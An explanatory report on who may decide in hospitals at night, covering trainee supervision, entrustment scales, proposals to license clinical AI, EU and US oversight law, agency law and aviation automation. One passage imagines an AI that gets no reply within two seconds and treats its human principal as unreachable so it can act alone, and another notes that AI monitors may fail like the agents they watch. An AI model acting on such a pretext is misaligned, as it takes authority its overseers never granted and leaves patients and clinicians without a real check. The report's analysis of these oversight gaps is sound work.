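A trial that left real patients without a senior to call would be hard to justify, but researchers could use a simulation. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012), in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, randomly assigned 54 residents to handle an emergency with a supervisor who was at a distance, immediately available or in the room. Adding a fourth group whose calls nobody answered would make the experiment more like the case of the woman with the suspected clot.

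### Hospitals with fewer specialists

Observational studies cover a wider range of hospitals, and one of them reached a different result. Kerlin and colleagues cite a study of 49 American intensive care units. In the 22 units where specialists did not routinely look after patients during the day, having a specialist on site at night was associated with 38% lower odds of death (confidence interval 3% to 61%), after adjustment for how ill the patients were. In the other 27 units, where a specialist had to be involved in every patient's care, there was no such association.

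In the same study, units with a specialist or a resident on site at night had less than half the odds of death of units with neither, whatever the daytime cover. This comparison comes closer to showing what happens when there is nobody to ask, but only 12 units had neither, and some of those had another kind of doctor. Hospitals also chose their own staffing, so the units with more doctors at night may have been better in other ways.

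Larger studies have not settled the question. *Nighttime intensivist staffing, mortality, and limits on life support* (2015) covered 270,742 patients in 143 American units and found no link between hospital mortality and the absence of a specialist at night. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* also found no link between night cover and mortality. But the most common arrangement in the English units was a registrar dedicated to the unit and a specialist on call for that unit alone, which is better cover than many wards have.

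These results are compatible with diminishing returns. The first doctor on site probably matters more than the second, and a night specialist probably adds most where patients see few specialists by day. If so, an AI adviser might help a small hospital with one junior doctor more than it would help the unit in Philadelphia. But the small hospital would also have fewer people to notice when the AI was wrong.

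### Why trainees hold back

A senior doctor on call by phone can help only if somebody calls. Kennedy and colleagues observed teams on general medical wards and in emergency departments at Canadian teaching hospitals for 216 hours, and interviewed team members. In 2007 they described three types of oversight, plus direct care by the supervisor when a case exceeds the trainee's competence. The last column of the table below applies this scheme to the hypothetical consultant at home.

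| Activity | What the senior does | What it requires at night |
|---|---|---|
| Routine oversight | Monitors trainees' work as planned in advance | A scheduled phone round |
| Responsive oversight | Double-checks or adds to the work after something raises a concern | Somebody to raise the concern |
| Backstage oversight | Checks without the trainee's knowledge | Access to the notes from home |
| Direct care | Treats the patient personally | A journey to the hospital |

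During the day, a consultant in the hospital can notice a worried nurse or glance at a chart. When the consultant is at home, responsive oversight depends largely on the junior calling, so it may not happen if the junior does not recognise a problem or does not want to mention it.

For their 2009 study of requests for support, Kennedy and colleagues added 36 in-depth interviews in which participants responded to filmed scenarios. Trainees considered the patient's needs, their own standing, whether the problem fell within their role, and how approachable the supervisor was. To avoid losing credibility by asking too often, they made a plan before asking, built a case for why the request mattered, chose whom to ask, or saved their questions for a good moment. Making a plan probably helps the patient, but waiting for a good moment to ask could be fatal if her blood pressure is falling.

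In *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) describe trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. Kennedy and colleagues suggest involving trainees when supervisors ask for help, to show trainees that independent doctors also do so.

It is less clear whether asking damages a trainee's standing. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* found the same types of oversight on another hospital's medical wards and followed what happened after supervisors stepped in. Supervisors often gave more support without thinking less of the trainee, and some questions did not affect their view of the trainee's competence. But the participants were volunteers, and most of the trainees were probably competent, so a weaker trainee might have been judged more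 harshly for asking.

*Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* (Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that did lower a supervisor's trust in a trainee. The paper draws on interviews with 20 supervisors in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years. One recalled hesitating to trust a fourth-year resident because the resident had asked something a second-year resident should have known.

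An AI adviser could have answered that question in private. The resident would have avoided embarrassment and the patient might have received the right treatment, but the supervisor would have lost a sign that the resident needed closer supervision. A hospital that encourages juniors to ask an AI simple questions therefore needs another way to find out what they don't know, such as asking them to explain their decisions without the AI's help.

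### On call but out of reach

A senior doctor listed on the rota can still be unavailable. *First-year residents' experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments* covers five hospitals. Only the largest reliably had senior doctors on site around the clock, and even there they might be operating, working in a trauma team or asleep. Residents were less willing to seek help in the evening and at night, and some conversations with seniors reached no conclusion. Not knowing whether help would be available added to the residents' uncertainty.

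Hospitals could list seniors' expected absences on the rota, which would require no AI and no extra doctors. A junior who knew that the consultant would be in theatre until four o'clock could then phone someone else at once, instead of possibly losing ten minutes finding out.

Junior doctors sometimes treat a senior as unavailable without asking. In *Complications Rate and a Multidimensional Analysis of Their Causes of Tube Thoracostomy*, a study of complications from chest drains, researchers asked doctors why they had not called their supervisors out of hours. One answered, "My supervisor might get angry if I call him." Others wanted the supervisor to rest or were too proud to ask. Many said they would insert the drain at night even if the patient was stable. One said the doctors had decided that whoever was on call should not ask another respiratory physician for support. This was what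 Ostrom calls a rule in use, and it left the on-call doctor with authority that the hospital may not have intended.

A call can also fail because the junior does not say what they need. *Exploring Junior Residents’ Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping* quotes a resident who wanted the supervisor to come in for a critically ill patient. Instead of asking, the resident said, "The patient is very bad, and I am not on call anymore." Residents who hinted like this tended to get advice by phone. A hospital could reduce such misunderstandings by requiring every call about a high-risk decision to include the question "Do you need to come in?"

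### Levels of entrustment

Medical training has a formal method for matching authority to trust. Entrustment is a supervisor's decision to let someone perform a task at a stated level of supervision. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* gives the scale that programmes most commonly use:

| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observe the task but not perform it |
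| 2 | Perform it under direct, proactive supervision |
| 3 | Perform it with a supervisor quickly available on request |
| 4 | Perform it with supervision at a distance or afterwards |
| 5 | Supervise more junior colleagues in it |

The scale combines trust with availability. A junior doctor at level 3 for clot-dissolving drugs may give one only if a senior is quickly available, so if nobody answers the phone, the junior may not give the drug even when the patient needs it immediately. A junior at level 4 still could. A hospital could therefore require at least one doctor on each night shift to have reached level 4 for every treatment that cannot wait. It would then need fewer fallback rules, but probably more experienced night staff.

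Some programmes assign levels through committees. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* collected these decisions, which covered 17 activities, twice a year from 15 programmes. On a ward, supervisors also make quick, informal decisions about what a trainee can safely do. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, reviewed 90 studies and found that supervisors first judge new trainees by their stage of training and colleagues' reports, then increasingly by what they see for themselves. Supervisors are more likely to trust trainees who know their own limits than those who are overconfident.

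Formal levels do not always match these judgements. The supervisors in Al-Sulaiman's study worked with each trainee for only three months. They described "fake" entrustment, in which they handed over responsibility without much real trust because workloads were high or rotations were short. A written scheme can also go unused. The paediatric residents in *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum* hesitated to ask busy seniors for assessments, while the seniors said they would have liked more requests. A hospital whose night rules depended on such assessments might have too few on record to staff the rota.

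### Entrusting tasks to an AI

Several recent proposals would extend this method to AI. In 2025, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues suggested in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that medical schools judge an AI tool by its ability, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (alignment with ethical principles) before trusting it with a task such as screening applicants.

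*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a scale of levels for AI tasks. Level 1 covers clerical help, and level 5 covers support for important judgements, such as identifying students who may be struggling. Level 0 is for decisions that schools should not entrust to an AI, such as grading students without review. The scale borrows the language of entrustment, but whereas a trainee at a higher level needs less supervision, an AI at a higher level needs more, because the levels rank tasks by how much damage an unreviewed error would do. A hospital committee that confused the two scales could make a serious mistake.

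For patient care, Bressman and colleagues propose licensing AI systems much as authorities license clinicians, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*. An AI would pass technical tests, then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited centre. Each hospital would decide which licensed functions to allow and could withdraw them if the results were poor. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly proposes "graduated authority", in which hospitals widen what an AI may do only as evidence accumulates.

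Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's 2026 proposal has stricter entry requirements. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to score at least the human median on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. Clinicians would then review its cases during a supervised period. After that, it might receive a temporary licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would pass serious cases, and those outside its licence, to a human.

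Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI could help most in such a clinic, but the human it hands cases over to is also hardest to reach there. The plan therefore needs a fallback rule, for the same reason the ward does. Without one, the AI could decide the easy cases, but nobody nearby would have the authority to decide the hard ones.

### Where the comparison with trainees fails

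Patil and colleagues note that an AI, unlike a trainee, does not learn from a supervisor's corrections, may get worse without warning after an update, and is not morally accountable for the outcome. Supervisors also have a stake in the outcome. One in Al-Sulaiman's study worried that "it is my name and my career at stake" if a trainee erred.

Correcting an AI can help more patients than correcting a trainee, because a developer can use doctors' corrections to improve the next version for every hospital that installs it. But a hospital's evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Bressman and colleagues would repeat an AI's tests every year, but if a hospital tests in January and the AI is updated in February, it could rely on the old version's results for eleven months. Retesting after each significant update would be safer.

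Consultants also come to trust juniors by questioning them, as Morgan and colleagues pointed out. An AI can answer questions too, but its explanation may not accurately describe how it produced the recommendation. The consultant would do better to ask for facts that somebody can check, such as the date of the woman's operation, than to judge the AI by how sensible its reasoning sounds.

A supervised period also gives limited assurance about rare errors. An AI that made a fatal error in 1% of cases would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. The same arithmetic applies to trainees, but supervisors have seen many trainees and know roughly what kinds of mistake to look for. A hospital can partly make up for this by testing the AI on thousands of past cases, more than any trainee could work through.

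The most important difference is that many hospitals can use the same AI. Suppose doctors in 100 hospitals each make one dangerous decision a night. Each decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The hospitals average two errors a night between them, and the chance of ten or more on the same night is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose they all let the same AI decide. It is right in every hospital on 99 nights out of 100, but on the other night a faulty update makes it wrong in all of them. The average falls to one error a night, but all 100 errors happen on the same night.

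On average, patients are safer with this AI. The hospitals would still need to prepare for a night when 100 bleeding patients need blood and intensive care at once. They could install updates at different times, so that a fault showed up in a few hospitals first. If hospitals pool their reports, a shared fault that harms many patients is easier to spot than one trainee's weakness, which may take months to become obvious.

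### AI and radiologists' time

An AI can also change who uses a scarce expert's time without taking over the expert's decision. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI support with the standard practice of two radiologists reading every mammogram.

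The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the system sent each examination to one or two radiologists based on its estimated risk, and helped them detect suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back.

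AI-supported mammography reduced the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If all the standard examinations were read twice, a 44% cut is equivalent to reading 88 of every 100 examinations once and the other 12 twice.

Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the rates, and Epocrates reports the other two results below.

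| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types.

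These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some were probably dangerous and would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been harmless, and longer follow-up would be needed to tell how many.

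The trial tested the sorting and the detection support together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Detection support may account for most of the extra cancers found, and sorting for most of the work saved. The same rule might not work with another AI. If that AI gave low risk scores to a type of cancer that single readers also tend to miss, the rule would remove the second reader from the examinations that most needed one.

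Gommers suggested, in comments reported by AJMC, that the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work and perhaps shorten waiting times. A hospital could try something similar with its on-call consultant by having an AI rank the night's cases by how much each would probably benefit from the consultant's review. But a mammogram can wait for a reader, and in the trial a radiologist read even those with the lowest risk scores. At night, a senior doctor might not review a patient whom the AI ranked too low.

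## Laws and professional rules on who may decide

Laws and professional rules limit whom a hospital may allow to order the clot-dissolving drug at night. Reading them as choice rules, in Ostrom's sense, means looking for who may decide, under what conditions, and what happens when that person can't be reached. Most describe in detail who may decide but contain little about what happens when nobody answers.

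### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. The first of its two main articles on oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

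The second article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Organisations remain free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could assign it to the consultant, the junior or both.

Neither article settles who may order the drug. An overseer can reject the AI's advice but may have no right to order the alternative. If the AI advises against the drug and the junior disagrees, the junior can ignore the advice but may still have to wait for the consultant.

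The articles also have no rule for an overseer who doesn't answer. A lawyer could argue that effective oversight during use implies availability, so a hospital whose only qualified overseer is asleep at home must not use the AI. That reading would deny juniors the AI's advice when they have nobody else to ask. The hospital could avoid this by training its night juniors as overseers. Article 26 does have a fallback for when a hospital can't reach the AI's provider after a serious incident: the provider's reporting rules then apply to the hospital.

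None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital may therefore have to meet these duties for its triage software eight months before it has to meet them for its AI adviser.

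Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore use an AI adviser bought in 2026 for years without either article applying, provided no update counted as a significant change.

Hospitals that want to prepare early have little official guidance on what effective oversight involves. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

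### Two people, or a judge within 24 hours

The AI Act has a stricter check for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. If only one qualified person is on duty, the organisation must not act on the match. This rule suits a stadium looking for banned fans, because it loses little by waiting.

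The two-person check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Someone who faces arrest or deportation after being misidentified may therefore have less protection than a football fan who could be turned away from a stadium.

The Act's clearest fallback rule covers police use of live biometric identification in public places and has applied since February 2025. Police normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Under the Act's operative wording, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, they may start without it in a justified emergency if they request it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35* page describes these as situations where obtaining authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible". The police must give reasons for not asking earlier, and if the judge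 refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

A hospital could copy part of this by letting a junior act alone only when it was objectively impossible to get the consultant's consent in time, and requiring the junior to explain why afterwards. A junior who never rang the consultant could not meet that condition. But late authorisation protects people partly because a refusal still has some effect, and a refusal would have no effect once the junior had given the drug.

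From December 2027, a looser rule will apply when police use AI to search for a suspect in recorded material. They may request authorisation beforehand or up to 48 hours afterwards, and the text does not limit later requests to urgent cases. An officer could therefore start the search without authorisation even when a judge is available.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

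Decisions based on health data face tighter limits. Letting an AI order the drug by itself, based on the woman's medical notes, would probably require her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and she may be too ill to consent.

A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it off. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does, is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The lender had formal authority, but the court looked at what determined the outcome. A hospital whose junior staff approved nearly everything the AI recommended could face a similar argument.

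Article 22 of the GDPR has no rule for cases where a human can't be reached. Human intervention can come after the decision, which helps someone refused a bank loan but is too late for someone who is already bleeding.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they had yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the existing Article 22 remained the law.

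### Insurers, doctors and weapons

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances.

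Insurers have a financial reason to wrongly refuse care, so it is sensible to require a clinician for refusals. The bill cannot ensure that the clinician spends more than a few seconds on each case. It also has no fallback for a shortage of reviewers, but an older California regulation has one for patients who still need care after doctors have stabilised them in an emergency. If the insurer doesn't respond to the hospital's request within half an hour, the regulation treats the care as authorised, so the insurer can't save money by not responding.

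Professional rules are less precise. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to work within their competence. They must also offer help in an emergency, taking account of their own safety, their competence and what other care is available. Both duties apply to the junior on the ward. The second gives some support for acting when nobody else can, but it does not specify how long to wait for the consultant or whether an AI's advice makes up for missing experience.

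The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve every target. Much of the control comes earlier, through testing and through reviews by senior officials before development and again before use.

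The directive allows for lack of time in several ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need. Certain defensive weapons that operators supervise are exempt from the reviews, including those that protect bases and ships from attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or obtain further input from its operator. Stopping is a reasonable default for a weapon but not on the ward, where it would leave the clot untreated.

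### When the principal cannot be reached

Long before AI, courts used the law of agency to deal with cases where the decision-maker could not be reached. An agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US common law, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated.

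An agent normally can't delegate its work to someone else. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) describes two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal has indicated consent. It may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen circumstances, when it can't feasibly communicate with the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. The agent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

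Emergencies can also let agents do things that would usually need permission. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives an example from the Second World War. An American company was selling champagne in a bottle that infringed a French producer's trademark. The producer's American importer had a duty to report such infringements but no express authority to sue. It could not ask for that authority while Germany occupied France, and the court let it sue anyway. *Section 52 Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, from an older treatise by Putney, adds that acting in an emergency is a duty as well as a right, and that the extra authority ends with the emergency.

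The rule is a useful model for a hospital, although the consultant is not the junior's principal in this legal sense. It would let the junior act when the consultant can't be reached, only as far as necessary, and only until the consultant calls back. But the common law developed it largely for events that nobody had planned for. A hospital can easily foresee that a consultant will sometimes miss a call at night, so it should write its own rule rather than leave the junior to rely on a general principle about emergencies.

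An AI can't currently be a subagent, because the Restatement requires agents to be people or organisations with legal capacity. Kolt uses the law as an analogy and suggests that the rule on subagents might be adapted to govern when AI agents may delegate to other AIs or to people. One difficulty is deciding whom the subagent must inform. If the ward's AI passed the estimate of bleeding risk to a second AI, and the second AI reported its uncertainty only to the first, the junior might never hear of it.

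An AI's speed creates another difficulty, which Kolt does not raise. An AI could message the consultant, get no reply within two seconds and treat communication as impossible. An emergency rule for AI would need a minimum waiting time based on how quickly people answer, with exceptions for patients who can't wait that long.

Agency law also relies on fines and bonuses, which may not influence an AI. Kolt points out that programming AI agents to care about their own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of the AI agents' failures come from incompetence, which better incentives would not fix. People would struggle to monitor agents that work very fast and on a huge scale, and AI monitors could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. An agent's duty to tell the principal important facts is also hard to apply to an AI, because researchers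 can't yet reliably establish what an AI "knows".

### Blame for following or overriding the AI

A junior with the legal power to override the AI may still be afraid to do so. In an invented example, a junior believes that a woman has an 80% chance of surviving if the junior follows the AI and an 85% chance if not. If she dies after an override, the junior expects a 50% chance that an investigation will find fault, because the records will show that the junior rejected the computer's advice, compared with a 10% chance of blame if she dies after the junior followed it.

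The junior's risk of blame is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% for overriding and 0.20 × 0.1 = 2% for following. Overriding is better for the patient but nearly four times as likely to get the junior blamed. If investigators instead blamed doctors mainly for trusting a machine, the junior would have a reason to reject good advice. A junior could also avoid the problem by never opening the AI's recommendation, since no disagreement would then be on record.

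The junior's interests no longer conflict with the patient's if investigators are equally likely to find fault after either choice. If they found fault one time in five, the junior's risk of being blamed would be 3% for overriding the AI and 4% for following it. A hospital could move towards this by judging both choices on whether the decision was reasonable given what the junior knew at the time. It could not bind the courts or the regulator, but it could promise not to discipline staff who met that test.

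The AI Act may add further pressure. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed its instructions for use. This encourages careful checking if the instructions are good, but poor instructions give the junior a reason to complete every listed step while the patient gets worse.

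### Whether the law should require a human

One argument for requiring a human decision-maker is accountability. A family can question a doctor, and a regulator can take away the doctor's licence. Another is contestability, because people affected by a decision need somebody who can listen to their objections and change it. A third is that a person may notice facts missing from the data.

However, the human review may be nominal. Kolt quotes Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who say it is nearly contradictory to ask people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled support this concern, since people working with an AI that was better than them at the task tended to do worse than the AI alone. Requiring a human also causes delay when no authorised person is free. It can also leave a junior to take the blame for a decision that the AI in effect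 made, which is poor accountability.

A law can meet some of these aims without a human deciding every case. The hospital can be accountable for choosing the AI and for the rules the AI follows. A doctor can hear a complaint the next morning, though by then it may be too late to help the patient. But the notes may omit something important, so somebody has to be at the bedside before the drug is given. That person need not be senior, and a signature would add little. For emergencies, a law requiring a trained person to look at the patient and confirm a few critical facts would probably prevent more harm than one requiring a consultant's approval by phone.

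The objection that human review causes delay is much weaker for decisions that can wait, such as an insurer's decision to refuse coverage. The law can reasonably require a human to make these decisions, as California does, provided that somebody also checks how much time the reviewers spend on each case.

The table compares the rules. Legal texts usually express trust as competence, training or testing.

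| Rule | Trust condition | Availability condition | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight (from 2027 or 2028) | Overseer is competent and trained | Implied at most | None for the decision itself |
| AI Act, two-person check (from 2027) | Both people are competent and trained | Two people must verify | Do not act on the match |
| AI Act, live identification by police | None | Prior authorisation is impossible to get in time | Start, then request it within 24 hours |
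| AI Act, police searches of recordings (from 2027) | None | None | Request authorisation within 48 hours |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | None | None |
| California, SB 1120 | Reviewer is licensed and competent | None | None, but an older rule treats 30 minutes' silence as approval for some care |
| General Medical Council guidance | Doctor's own competence | What other care is available | Offer help in an emergency |
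| US Directive 3000.09 | Testing and senior review | Exemption for some urgent defence | End the attack or get operator input |
| Common law of agency | Agent's belief is reasonable | Principal cannot feasibly be reached | Do what is necessary until the emergency ends |

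## Deployed systems in which AI may act

Some organisations already give machines authority that a pilot, a doctor or a software developer would normally hold. The table compares five such systems by who usually decides, what transfers authority to the machine, and why people trust it.

| System | Who usually decides | What transfers authority | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland, which lands a small aircraft | Pilot | Someone presses a button, the pilot stops responding, or cabin pressure falls too low | Certification before use |
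| Airborne collision avoidance | Pilots, following a controller's instructions | Another aircraft comes dangerously close | Certification and international rules |
| Utah's AI prescription renewals | Doctor | Doctors have checked enough of the AI's earlier decisions | Staged review of real cases |
| IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease | Eye specialist | The patient is eligible and the photographs are clear | A clinical trial |
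| Claude Code, which writes and runs software | User | The user approves actions in advance or accepts an automated check | The developer's tests and the user's experience |

In aviation, authority shifts in response to an event during the flight, whereas in Utah and in Claude Code it shifts as people gain confidence in the AI, whether or not anyone is available. A hospital rule that let the AI decide when the consultant didn't answer would be most like the Autoland rule.

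### An aircraft that landed itself

Autoland and collision avoidance follow rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. A medical AI that has learned from data can fail in ways its developers never anticipated, so the reliability of these aviation systems is no evidence that the medical AI is safe. Aviation's experience of transferring authority between people and machines does apply to medical AI.

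Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the system engaged by itself, and the pilots chose to monitor it instead of switching it off because flying conditions were complex. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* adds that they had put on oxygen masks. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

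The system took over because low cabin pressure is a sign that pilots may soon be unconscious, but these pilots were still conscious and available. This did no harm, partly because they could have taken control back at any time. A hospital that treats an unanswered call as a sign that a consultant is unavailable will also sometimes be wrong, and a consultant who rings back two minutes later cannot reverse the decision if a clot-dissolving drug has already been given.

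The more often a system wrongly treats the human as unavailable, the better its own decisions have to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic system crashes in one landing in ten and that healthy pilots almost never crash. If the pilots are unconscious, the system saves nine flights in ten. If they are well but let it land, it loses one flight in ten that would have been safe. It therefore saves more flights than it loses as long as more than one activation in ten is genuine. A medical AI with the same error rate would need a higher proportion of genuine activations, because a patient who waits for the consultant may well survive.

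Some fighter aircraft transfer authority for only a few seconds. The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

### The Überlingen collision

A machine's authority can also be unclear when people still make the decisions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying more than 40 schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and coordinates its instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

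The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. Seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb, but they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS, which instructed them to descend, so both aircraft descended. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators BFU, records that all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

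The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. In BFU's published transcript, one member says that the system is telling them to climb, and another replies that the controller is guiding them down. The first then asks, "Descend?" Like some of the obstetrics trainees who reported clinical facts to a mistaken supervisor, this crew member stated the relevant fact without openly objecting. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the crew to climb faster.

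BFU concluded that the design of TCAS required pilots to follow such an instruction, FlightGlobal reports. But the written rules did not make this clear. The official causes listed by Aviation Safety Network include incomplete and partly contradictory international and national regulations. National regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the regulations differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

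The controller was also working alone, because the air traffic company had for years tolerated a practice in which one controller rested on quiet nights while the other worked. Like an overloaded consultant, he was therefore reachable, but he gave the instruction too late to leave the crew much time.

The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source of instructions, but one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Similarly, on the ward, a junior might start the clot-dissolving drug on the AI's advice while a surgeon, on the consultant's orders, prepares to remove the clot. Either treatment might have worked alone, but operating on a patient who has just had the drug could cause catastrophic bleeding.

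International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, but pilots may still obey the controller. In an incident that Swiss investigators reported in 2013, a crew followed TCAS at first but then obeyed air traffic control, and their aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another.

A hospital should copy the practice of deciding in advance which instruction takes precedence, but it need not be the machine's. TCAS needs only the other aircraft's position, for which it has up-to-date measurements, whereas the AI on the ward depends on notes that may omit the patient's latest bleeding.

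### Consultations that a doctor reviews later

Medical systems usually start with less authority. In the clinic study of a conversational diagnostic AI, for example, the AI took patients' histories before the patients saw their doctor. Doctronic, an American company, similarly lets members of the public describe their symptoms to its AI for free, after which they can pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor.

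Doctronic's evidence for this service is in its proposal to the state of Utah, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In 500 urgent-care video consultations, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed cases with different diagnoses judged the AI better in 36.1% of them.

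The gap between 81% agreement on diagnosis and 99.2% on treatment suggests that many disagreements about the diagnosis would not have affected treatment. That is reassuring for urgent care by video, where several minor illnesses may call for the same rest and fluids. It is less reassuring on the ward, where a clot and a serious infection can both cause breathlessness and low blood pressure but need very different treatment. The comparison also did not measure whether patients recovered, and Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote it.

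### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, Doctronic's AI assesses requests to renew prescriptions. The company's proposal presents this as an answer to the state's shortage of doctors. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and some counties have no providers.

State and federal laws do not normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

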